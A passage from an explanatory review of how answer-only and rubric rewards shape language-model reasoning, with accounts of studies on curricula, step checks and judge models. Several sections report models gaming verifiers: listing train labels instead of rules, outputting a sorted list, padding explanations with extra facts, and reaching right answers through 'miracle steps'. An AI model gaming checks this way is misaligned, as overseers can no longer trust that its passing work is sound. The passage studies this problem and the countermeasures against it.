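A later experiment with the same starting model fits this explanation. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that transforms strings of digits and one of its outputs, then asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. The reward came from running the function on the proposed inputs, so a rough estimate earned no reward. On new functions of similar difficulty, the trained model used the method Pang and Wang hoped to see, working backwards through the function, in 85% of its solutions.

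The model didn't consistently work backwards when the problems became harder, for example with longer outputs. On three of the four harder sets, it worked backwards in fewer than half of its solutions. In the rest, it guessed whole strings one after another, often until it ran out of space. Its accuracy was 6% on functions that change the length of the string. Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that had a single solution, which nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder problems. Rewarding only the answer taught the method both times, but whether the model kept using it depended on the training problems.

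Alam and Rastogi's results come from two narrow tasks and small models. They repeated their comparison of the base and trained models with Llama-3.1-8B, which was more accurate overall but showed similar trends. A larger model might carry out both methods reliably enough for the answer-only reward to favour them. An answer reward can also provably lead a model to the intended algorithm, given suitable training data. So the experiment shows that an answer reward can leave a model with poor solutions even when the right method is known and named in the prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary mathematical training.

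### Rewarding only the sorting step

Scheduling begins with sorting the activities by finish time, and a program can check the order exactly. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only this step, accuracy on the task fell to nearly zero.

The model had learned to give the sorted list as its answer. In the example above, it would answer 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, which includes all five activities, even those that overlap. Sorting was a correct and useful step, but the reward did not depend on what the model did next.

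This collapse came from treating one necessary step as if it were the goal. It didn't require a faulty checker, unlike cases where a model learns to exploit the errors of a trained step scorer. An obvious remedy is to reward both the sorting and the final list, with enough weight on the list that sorting alone is never the best option.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, saw a milder version of the same problem. Their models had to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming enough facts to force the decision and no unnecessary ones. A program could check both conditions without error. When the reward put too much weight on including enough facts, the model padded its answers with extra ones. A reward that put most weight on getting the exact set changed how the model searched, but accuracy on new cases rose by only 3 points,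 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A model with 4 billion parameters was also trained directly on the right method, using 2,000 worked examples. The method starts with all the facts and tests them one at a time, removing each one that isn't needed. The model found an exact set in 92% of cases under the policy it had trained on, which had ten features, and in 48% of cases under three unfamiliar policies. One of these had only three features, but the model still made about ten checks, as it had in training. It had learned the sequence of actions, but not that the number of checks depends on the number of features.

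### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

A model can also exploit an answer check when the answer is meant to be a general rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives the cars and direction, east or west, of several trains, and the model must find a short rule that explains which trains go east. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

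A simple checker tests whether the proposed rule labels all the given trains correctly. The statement "train 0 goes east" passes, although it explains nothing and can't classify a new train. Some models wrote plain lists of such statements. Others wrote lists that looked like rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0 or car 10", where the numbers name particular cars.

Helff and colleagues detected these lists by renaming every train and car while keeping colours and other properties the same. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the one with new names.

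On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 shortcuts. On the 250 hardest, it gave 184 shortcuts and a valid rule only 3% of the time. None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR gave any shortcuts. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that shortcuts are a systematic failure of models trained with RLVR. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also gave no shortcuts, while a version of OLMo with a longer period of reinforcement learning gave 13. OpenAI's models are only presumed to have been trained with RLVR.

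The group's later results make the pattern look even less general. Of the 56 models and settings in AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, only nine gave more than ten shortcuts, and eight of those were OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave none, and Gemini 3 Flash found a valid rule for about 81% of the puzzles.

Helff and colleagues also argue that models take more shortcuts when they spend longer reasoning. That holds for GPT-5 Mini, but not consistently for other models on the leaderboard:

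| Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |

Finished models differ in many ways besides the reward used to train them, so comparing them can't isolate the reward's effect. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in the same way except for the checker. They used the original check to reward one copy and the renamed version to reward the other.

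For the first copy, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the one on the renamed check levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between companies' models, though it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

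Like the whole-list reward for scheduling, the better checker made the shortcut fail by requiring more of the final output, without checking the model's reasoning. But it would still accept some poor rules. A model could describe every eastbound train in full, by the colour and shape of each of its cars, and join the descriptions with "or". As long as no westbound train fitted any of them, the rule would still pass after renaming, but it would be no better than a list of names at classifying a new train. Testing the rule on trains that the model hadn't seen would expose the problem.

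## When the training data lead an answer reward to the intended method

Helff and colleagues removed a shortcut by changing what the checker tests, but a developer can instead change the training problems. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove for one simple task that an answer-only reward leads a small model to the direct method if the training set contains enough easy problems. Without any easy problems, the model learns almost nothing.

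### Two ways to reach the end of a chain

The model sees a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of equal length, followed by a starting point on one of them. It has to name the last point of that chain. For example:

Y→Z, P→Q, X→Y, R→S, W→X, Q→R; start at Q

The chains are P→Q→R→S and W→X→Y→Z, so the answer is S. The model writes one point at a time and stops as soon as it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it stops at the right end and 0 otherwise, regardless of the route.

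A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't always name the end of the chain in a single step, because it has a fixed number of layers and the number of arrows to follow grows with the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers, some chain length makes a perfect score impossible unless the model writes out points along the way. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about which problems circuits of constant depth can solve. It guarantees failure on only one input, so it doesn't show how often a model that answers in a single step would be wrong.

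A transformer with just one layer can do that. To choose the next point, it gives every arrow a weight: *f* if the arrow leaves the current point, *b* if it arrives there, and *g* if it does neither. A point's score is the sum of the weights of all arrows that start or end at it. The probability of choosing a point is proportional to e raised to its score, except that the model can't choose the current point again.

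Suppose *f* is 12 and the other two weights are 0. At Q, the arrow Q→R gives R a score of 12, and every other available point scores 0, so the model almost certainly moves to R. It then moves from R to S in the same way and stops.

If *b* increases to 14, the arrow P→Q gives P a score of 14 at Q, against 12 for R, so the model goes back to P about seven times as often as it goes on to R. From P it returns to Q, so it mostly moves between the two. It occasionally reaches R, but usually turns back there as well. It hardly ever leaves the chain, because the points on the other chain still score 0.

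| | Direct (*b* = 0) | Wandering (*b* = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from Q to R | over 99.9% | 12% |
| Average number of steps to finish | 2 | about 141 |
| Chance of the right answer | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a model can wander for any length of time and still earn a reward as close to 1 as you like.

### What the easy problems contribute

Early in training, the model often jumps to a distant point by mistake. The jump is equally likely to land on either chain, so the answer that follows has an even chance of being correct.

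As a simplified example, suppose the model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise makes a jump of this kind. From two steps away, it arrives without a jump in 64% of rollouts and is right by luck in half of the rest, so it is right 82% of the time. From 40 steps away, it arrives without a jump in about one in 7,500 rollouts, so it is right barely more than 50% of the time. Raising the chance of a forward step to 81% would raise the average reward by 0.8 percentage points on the short problem, almost 200 times the increase of 0.004 points on the long one.

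Wen and colleagues' theorem implies that the update here favors rollouts that follow the chain, because they are right more often than rollouts that skip steps. But on long problems, rollouts that follow the chain are so rare that the update hardly changes the model.

Ran-Milo and colleagues turn this into two theorems. In the first, a share *c* of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, and the rest start far away, at distances that grow in proportion to the chain length *n*. After a training time of at most n²/(cε²), up to a constant factor, the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point. This holds for any starting point, including ones that never appeared in training. Halving *c* doubles the bound on the training time.

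In the second theorem, every training problem starts far from the end of the chain. Training then barely changes the model's behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

The first theorem also explains why the model doesn't learn to wander. Training makes forward steps more likely, and backward steps and switches between chains less likely. Intuitively, each extra step is another chance to jump to the wrong chain, so wandering lowers the expected reward while jumps are common. If the model almost never jumped at the start of training, wandering and moving straight forward would both earn nearly full reward, so rewarding the answer would barely favor one over the other. Ran-Milo and colleagues rule out that case by assumption.

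The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The transformer has one layer and uses linear attention, which leaves out the usual rescaling of the weights. It writes only points, never arrows, and never repeats the current point.
- Before training, it is already more likely to step forward than backward, by a fixed margin, and it has a substantial chance of switching chains.
- It starts with no preference for particular points.
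- Training changes the weights that the model gives to arrows, but not how the arrows pass those weights on.
- Training follows the exact average gradient continuously, without the noise of sampled rollouts.

The second assumption matters most for whether the model learns the right concepts. Under this assumption, the model already has a slight tendency to use the right method, and the reward strengthens that tendency.

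Several of the other assumptions seem to have been made for convenience. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained one-layer models in the ordinary way, using sampled rollouts and small random starting values, with all the parameters free to change. In one experiment, the chains had 12 points and no training problem needed more than four steps. The trained model solved every test problem by going straight along the chain, including those that needed 11 steps.

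### Equations with answers of 0 or 1

To see whether language models behave similarly, Ran-Milo and colleagues wrote systems of 15 equations in shuffled order. Every variable is 0 or 1, and the model has to find one of them. A tiny version would be:

z = (y + 1) mod 2, x = 1, y = (x + 1) mod 2; find z

"Mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2, so y is 0 and z is 1. A problem's depth is the length of the longest path of dependencies from a given value to the target, which is two here. In the full task, a variable can depend on two others, so the paths can branch.

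They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding the final answer and the required format. The test was 1,000 problems of depth 14.

| Depth of the training problems | Qwen, % right | Llama, % right |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6 | 98.6 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%, so training on only the hardest problems taught the models almost nothing about them. If Qwen guessed whenever it couldn't solve a problem, it solved about 6% of them when it scored 52.9% and about 92% when it scored 96.2%. The models that never saw a problem deeper than 9 also did far better on depth 14 than the models trained only on depth 14.

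A broader training set is also more varied, so variety could have been the cause. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen on two sets, each with three levels of difficulty and the same share of problems at the hardest level. Qwen scored 96.8% when the levels were easy, medium and hard, but 52.9% when they were the three hardest. Easy problems were not enough by themselves, since a model trained only on very simple ones also failed at depth 14. The one-layer models didn't fail in this way.

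On a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, Qwen used the intended method in 98 of 100 correct solutions, according to another language model, GPT-5.1. Qwen traced the dependencies back from the target to a known value and then calculated forwards. Nobody had shown it this method or asked it to reason step by step.

This result is nearly the opposite of what Alam and Rastogi found with scheduling and subsequences, probably in large part because the tasks differ. A model can often estimate the length of a subsequence correctly, but it has no comparable way to estimate whether the last of 14 linked variables is 0 or 1. Any method that skips the calculation is right only about half the time, so once the model can carry out the calculation often enough, the reward strengthens only the calculation.

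### Steps in difficulty

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a training set contains both easy and hard problems but few in between. In the task, the model has to apply a list of operations to a starting state in the right order. It can already perform each operation, but has to learn which one comes next.

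The size of the update from a problem with L steps is roughly proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ measures how clearly the model favours the right operation at each step. When Δ is 0.8, the first factor is about 0.33 for five steps but 0.00004 for 45. Practice on the five-step problems raises Δ, and at 0.95 the factor for 45 steps has reached 0.10. The second factor works against this, because it shrinks as the model masters the easy problems. If the next level is much harder, the easy problems have almost stopped contributing by the time the hard ones begin to.

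Huang and colleagues prove that training stalls for a long time between levels when the gaps between them are large, but progresses fairly smoothly when the gaps are moderate. They also prove that supervised training on each intermediate step can teach a model to solve long problems on which training with the answer reward alone gets stuck.

They found a similar pattern in multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 training steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. A wrong method almost never produces the correct ten-digit product by luck, so in almost every group all rollouts get a reward of 0, and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. But when the training set included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths in order,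 from shortest to longest. When the training set had large gaps between lengths, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero throughout training.

In their theory, Huang and colleagues assume that applying the operations in a different order, or repeating some of them, almost never leads to the right final state, so a right answer is strong evidence of the right steps. This assumption excludes cases like the fraction problem, where striking out the exponents is a wrong operation that gives the right answer. The theory therefore explains when an answer reward can teach a long calculation, but it doesn't show that training with that reward would favor the calculation over a shortcut that also gives the right answer.

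### Problems just beyond the model's range

Nobody outside the company that built a commercial language model knows exactly what it was trained on before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models from scratch, using only generated arithmetic problems.

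A program builds each problem by putting a dependency graph into words. The graph shows which quantities determine which others. In one example, a city has three public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and two medical schools. The city therefore has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, and a later step uses this total to calculate a quantity for another city. The text doesn't include the rule that the total is the sum of the three types, so the model has to supply that step. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

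Because the graph is known, a program can check every step by comparing the quantities that the model defines with the graph. Each required quantity must be present, have the right value and depend on the right earlier quantities. Extra steps don't count against the solution. Zhang and colleagues count a solution as correct only if every step passes and the final answer is right, and all their pass@k figures use this standard.

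The check can reject valid reasoning because, like the rubric that marked down Solution C, it rewards a particular derivation. Suppose a model reasons that the city has as many high schools as elementary schools, so it doubles the number of elementary schools and adds two. This is sound and gives 8, but it fails the check because the sum leaves out the number of high schools and so doesn't match the graph.

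Zhang and colleagues trained the base model on ten billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of it with GRPO and an answer reward, each on a different range of difficulty.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems given enough tries. It could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but not reliably. Training on those raised pass@128 both on that range and on 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. Lucky answers can't explain the gains, because a solution counted only if every step was right. In training on problems with 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped improving.

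Zhang and colleagues call the productive range of problems the model's "edge of competence". They suggest that this range reconciles the two sides of the dispute over pass@k, since standard mathematics benchmarks cover material that base models have already seen often. They advise training on problems that the model usually gets wrong but can solve if given many tries, and choosing new ones as the model improves.

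The gain also depends on how much the model has learned beforehand. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the hardest problems in the base model's training and kept the reinforcement learning the same. When those problems made up 20%, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When the base model had seen many more of them, it started out better and gained less.

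Ran-Milo and colleagues used the same base model to test their own prediction, this time on problems with 20 operations. Pass@128 was 43% after training on those problems alone, 85% after training on problems with 10 to 20 operations, and 79% after training on problems with 10 to 17. They checked only the final answers, so some of these successes could be lucky. The "easy" problems in this test were at the limit of what the base model had seen, so what counts as easy depends on the model.

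### A small amount of prior exposure

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can carry a method over to an unfamiliar setting. They trained base models on zoo problems that took 2 to 20 operations and school problems that took only two. The mathematics was the same in both settings. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the base models' training data. During reinforcement learning, half of the problems were about zoos and half about schools, with up to 20 operations.

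When very simple school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the training data, the models failed to learn the longer ones. At 1%, or roughly 100 million tokens, they learned even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The models had to know how the basic relations work in the school setting before they could apply the longer structures they knew from zoo problems.

The threshold depends on what the earlier examples contain and on what reinforcement learning adds. In a separate experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of the base model's training but ranged from 2 to 20 operations. That model transferred well to school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When school problems made up 1% of the base model's training but all had two operations, there was little transfer if they made up at most 1% of the reinforcement learning data. When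 they made up 10% of that data, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

An answer reward can only strengthen a solution that the model sometimes writes. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between a base model having the component skills and having some chance of combining them into a complete solution. In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that a model could perform every component reliably and still fail to improve, because its rollouts never contained a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, the rollouts contained some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

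Developers can provide this preparation on purpose. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training with the same amount of compute, using problems at the edge of the model's range. One was reinforcement learning alone, and the other combined it with ordinary text prediction. The combination scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems.

### Rewarding the steps when the right steps are known

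The known graphs also allowed Zhang and colleagues to reward reasoning without a trained scorer. Their first formula combines the answer and the steps:

reward = w × answer + (1 − w) × share of steps correct

where "answer" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and w sets the balance. Their second formula is stricter:

reward = answer if every step is correct, 0 otherwise

The table applies them to three possible solutions of a problem with ten steps, with w at 0.2.

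| Solution | Answer only | Combined | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 10 steps correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, 5 steps correct | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 9 steps correct | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The combined reward ranks a nearly complete derivation above a lucky answer, so the model would get credit for the correct factoring in Solution D. The strict reward gives no credit for lucky answers, but it doesn't help a model until the model gets an entire solution right.

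Zhang and colleagues trained models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using different versions of the reward. Checking the steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. A weight of 0.2 on the answer and 0.8 on the steps gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning, and the strict reward also improved results substantially. Structural errors, in which the steps of a solution don't fit together as the graph requires, became less common.

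This is good evidence that a step reward can improve reasoning on problems longer than those in training. But the gain in pass@1 is hard to interpret, because the test uses the same step check as the reward. Some of the gain could come from problems the model already answered correctly, where it now writes its steps to match the graph. The answer reward could improve the steps only indirectly, so a difference of 4 or 5 points is fairly small. It is also much smaller than the effect of choosing the right range of difficulty.

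The experiment also required the correct graph, which the program had drawn before it wrote the problem. Ordinary mathematics problems rarely come with such a graph, and many have several correct derivations. A developer would usually have to replace the exact check with a learned process reward model or another approximation.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the harm such an approximation can do. They again studied explanations of why an access policy allows or blocks a request, and scored each one from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing or irrelevant facts. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning.

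An exact reward for the model's reasons raised their score to an average of 0.871 over two runs. A reward for the decision alone left that score at 0.714. The model already made the right decision in practically every rollout, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from. A third reward checked that the explanation included enough facts but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model trained with this reward scored 0.940 on that check, but its true score fell to 0.667 because it learned to cite about eight facts where three were enough.

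## Correct answers from invalid derivations in competition mathematics

Competition problems come with an answer but no graph of the correct steps, so someone has to read a solution to find out whether its derivation is valid. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues had solutions read from a model they had trained themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, on about 9,000 problems with an answer-only reward, using PPO instead of GRPO. The model then wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

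Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions had reached right answers. Four annotators trained in advanced mathematics then read the solutions, sorted the flawed ones and revised the list.

### Six kinds of false positive

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without checking that x is positive, which it happens to be | 34 |
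| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Gets x = −827 from a wrong equation, then writes the correct x = 73 in the next step | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the one with the largest area turns out to be | 18 |
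| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These flaws vary widely in seriousness. A solution that forgets to check the sign of x may still use the right method, and a stray minus sign is weak evidence of whether the model understood the problem. A miracle step, where the solution jumps to the correct answer without deriving it, leaves no method to assess. The share of false positives (correct answers with invalid derivations) is therefore different from the share of solutions that lack the right concept.

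One solution combines several of these flaws. The problem asks for two functions, f and g, that satisfy a given equation. After two failed attempts, the model writes in its fourth step that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. This is correct but does not follow from the earlier steps. The model checks only n = 1 and declares that the functions work for every n. In the fifth step it needs f²(n), which means f applied twice and therefore equals n, but it writes n². Checking n = 1 could not have revealed this error, because 1² is also 1. The solution earns the full reward because its final answer is right.

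### A test for remembered answers

Yuan and colleagues suspected that in a miracle step, the model remembers the answer from its training text but can't reconstruct a derivation. To test this, they made the model give an answer with no working. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once, to list its 64 leading candidates. The correct answer was on the list for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other false positives.

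The gap fits the memory explanation but doesn't establish it. Yuan and colleagues call the link a correlation and mention easy problems, guessable answers and rough approximations as other possible causes. In the functional equation, for example, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 are about the simplest functions there are, so a model that tried simple candidates would find them without having seen the problem.

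The mix of problems could matter too. The share of solutions whose correct answer was on the list ranged from 33% to 73% across the four sources, so miracle steps would have a high rate if most of them came from the source with the most guessable answers. The counts are also small. If the probe covered the 21 miracle steps in the table above, a 20-point gap is about four solutions.

A better test would use problems published after the model's training data ended, or old problems with changed numbers. If miracle steps were just as common on those problems, memorized answers couldn't be their main cause.

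### Leading models on 32 selected problems

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether stronger models produce false positives. They collected 32 problems that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 each wrote one solution per problem, and the annotators read the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Of these, unsound | Share unsound |
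|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These percentages can't serve as general rates, because every problem on the list can be answered correctly through unsound reasoning that a small model can find, and that may not be true of many ordinary problems. The ranking is also uncertain, because o4-mini's solutions were so brief that the annotators sometimes found them hard to assess. The table does establish that stronger models can also reach right answers by unsound reasoning.

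One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

A short solution uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), respectively, and the product of these bounds is 32ab. The equation holds only if the two terms in each bracket are equal, so the only solution is the pair a = 1/2, b = 1.

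Claude Sonnet 4 found the correct pair by trial, reported some other values that failed, and declared the pair the only one. GPT-5 overlooked a possible zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made an error in a change of variables. All three solutions count as false positives, but Claude's is the clearest case of a missing concept, because trying values can show that a pair exists but can't rule out all the others.

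### Turning a marking scheme into a reward

Yuan and colleagues then built a reward meant to remove such solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for every training problem. The schemes had to target the known flaws, for example by requiring an explicit check that a condition holds or a stated link between one step and the next.

Yuan and colleagues' example marking scheme is for a proof that four given points form a square. It gives one point for stating a strategy, six for establishing the properties and three for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the figure could be a rhombus that isn't a square. Any valid method can earn all ten points. Yuan and colleagues dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer.

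Next, Gemini used the schemes to score a range of solutions from 0 to 10. The small model had written some of them and Gemini itself had written others. Yuan and colleagues used the scores to train another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base as a *rubric reward model*. It learned to imitate Gemini's marking, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

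If the rubric model gives a 7 to a solution that Gemini gave a 4, it receives a reward of 0.7. The solver was trained with the rubric model's score divided by 10 in place of the answer reward, and the rest of the setup was unchanged.

The rubric model detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a general process reward model and 0.55 for a Qwen3-4B model that was simply given the list of six flaws. False positives made up 98% of the solutions the rubric model scored 0 and 18% of those it scored 10.

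That 18% matters more in training than in a one-off test, because the solver can learn to write the kinds of unsound solution that get full marks. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger do much more damage than random ones. They also cite a checker whose rate of rejecting wrong solutions fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. The rubric model has a similar weakness, since it stays fixed while the solver changes. Yuan and colleagues list the fixed rubric model as a limitation, though they worry mainly that it will undervalue new but valid reasoning.

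### Fewer miracle steps, more small slips

| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024, AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified pass@1024, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the verified score is about 8 problems with answer-only training and about 19 with the other method. The table compares two trained models rather than a trained model with its base model, so part of the difference may come from answer-only training lowering the score. Yue and colleagues found that such training can reduce the number of problems a model solves with many tries.

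The solutions to one geometry problem illustrate the change in errors. Each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

The answer-trained model worked backwards but counted each of the three movements in a round as a whole round. It therefore undid six movements, or two real rounds, instead of six rounds, and stopped at (−7, −1). This is the right answer because two rounds always return a point to where it was, but the model's derivation did not use this fact. If the problem had four rounds instead of six, the same method would give (−7, 3), which is wrong.

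The rubric-trained model wrote one round as (x, y) → (−x, −y + 2), showed that two rounds cancel out, and concluded that six rounds do as well. While checking the result by running the process forwards, it miscopied (7, 3) as (7, 1). This solution also counts as a false positive, of the "outcome irrelevance" type. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer, more detailed solutions, which offer more chances for error. That explanation is plausible for this example, and if it is right, the rise matters little compared with the fall in miracle steps.

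The 71% fall in miracle steps probably overstates the improvement, however, because the error counts leave out every solution to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Yuan and colleagues explain that a rubric reward can't correct flaws that the rubric doesn't detect. Training on the rubric could also encourage those flaws.

Human labels show a more modest improvement than Gemini's verdicts. To check those verdicts, the annotators read correct-answer solutions by both models, from four attempts per problem. They found 152 of 403 (38%) unsound for the answer-trained model and 153 of 457 (33%) for the rubric-trained model. The rubric-trained model's correct answers were thus only slightly more likely to come with sound reasoning, and a difference of that size could be chance. The increase in the number of sound solutions, from 251 to 304, is more convincing evidence of improvement.

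### Separating the rubric from its teacher

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions. The human labels give little sign that, as a judge, it favoured the rubric-trained model, which had been trained on its scores. Gemini identified 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered unsound. It missed eight by the answer-trained model and one by the rubric-trained model, so its misses would have helped the answer-trained model more.

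Gemini's main fault was being too strict. Of the 388 solutions it marked as flawed, the annotators judged 93 (24%) to be sound. The reported F1 of 0.90 doesn't show this because it measures how well Gemini identifies sound solutions. The same counts give an F1 of 0.85 for identifying flawed ones. The annotators were also allowed to consult large language models while reading, so their labels may not be fully independent of such models' output.

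Other tests suggest that model judges miss more flaws when the final answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested the newer Gemini 3 Flash on solutions in which people had marked the errors. The model detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. Yuan and colleagues may have avoided some of this problem by telling their judge what kinds of flaw to look for and asking it to explain how a flawed solution had still reached the right answer.

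Gemini's scores might have improved the model as much without any rubrics. The rubric-trained model learned from scores that originated with Gemini, a much stronger model, while the answer-trained model had only an answer key. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that testing it would cost too much, because scoring every step directly would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem. But they had already asked Gemini to score whole solutions against the rubrics. Having it score the same solutions without the rubrics would take no more calls, and a reward model trained on those scores would be a reasonable control.

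The graded scale is another possible cause. An answer reward gives the model no guidance on problems it never solves, but a score from 0 to 10 still separates promising attempts from hopeless ones. This could explain why ordinary pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, rose by 26 points. Later work, such as *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, ties rubric items to individual steps.

### False positives during training

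In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how false positives, which they call "flawed positives", change while a model learns. Before doing any reinforcement learning of their own, they tested three models of different sizes and types. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged between 20% and 40% of the solutions with correct answers to be flawed.

One example comes from AIME 2024. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the question asks for the sum of the members of A. Each member a contributes 2^(a−1) sets, because each smaller positive integer can be included or left out. Written as a sum of different powers of two, 2,024 is 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so the members of A are 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, which add up to 55.

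Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrongly subtracted 1 from each count, then tried the sets {1}, {1, 2} and so on, none of which worked. It settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which would give 1,023 sets, about half the number required. However, the sum of these numbers is 55, which is also the correct answer.

When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer-only reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed solutions stayed at about 30%. Their earlier results had suggested that this share would fall as a model improved. In those results, flawed solutions made up a large share of the correct answers to problems a model rarely solved, and a much smaller share for problems it usually solved.

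A model can improve even if the share of its right answers that rest on flawed reasoning stays constant. If that share stays at 30% while accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, sound solutions rise from 14% of all attempts to 42%, which agrees with the theorem that an answer reward favours sound reasoning on average. But the reward also strengthens flawed solutions that reach the right answer, which rise from 6% of attempts to 18%.

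The result conflicts with that of Wen and colleagues, who trained a larger model on problems from the same DAPO collection and found that the share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning rose from the first training steps. The two groups used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the conflict. Nobody has yet applied both judges to the same training run, which would be an easy way to narrow down the cause.

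### A penalty that depends on the group

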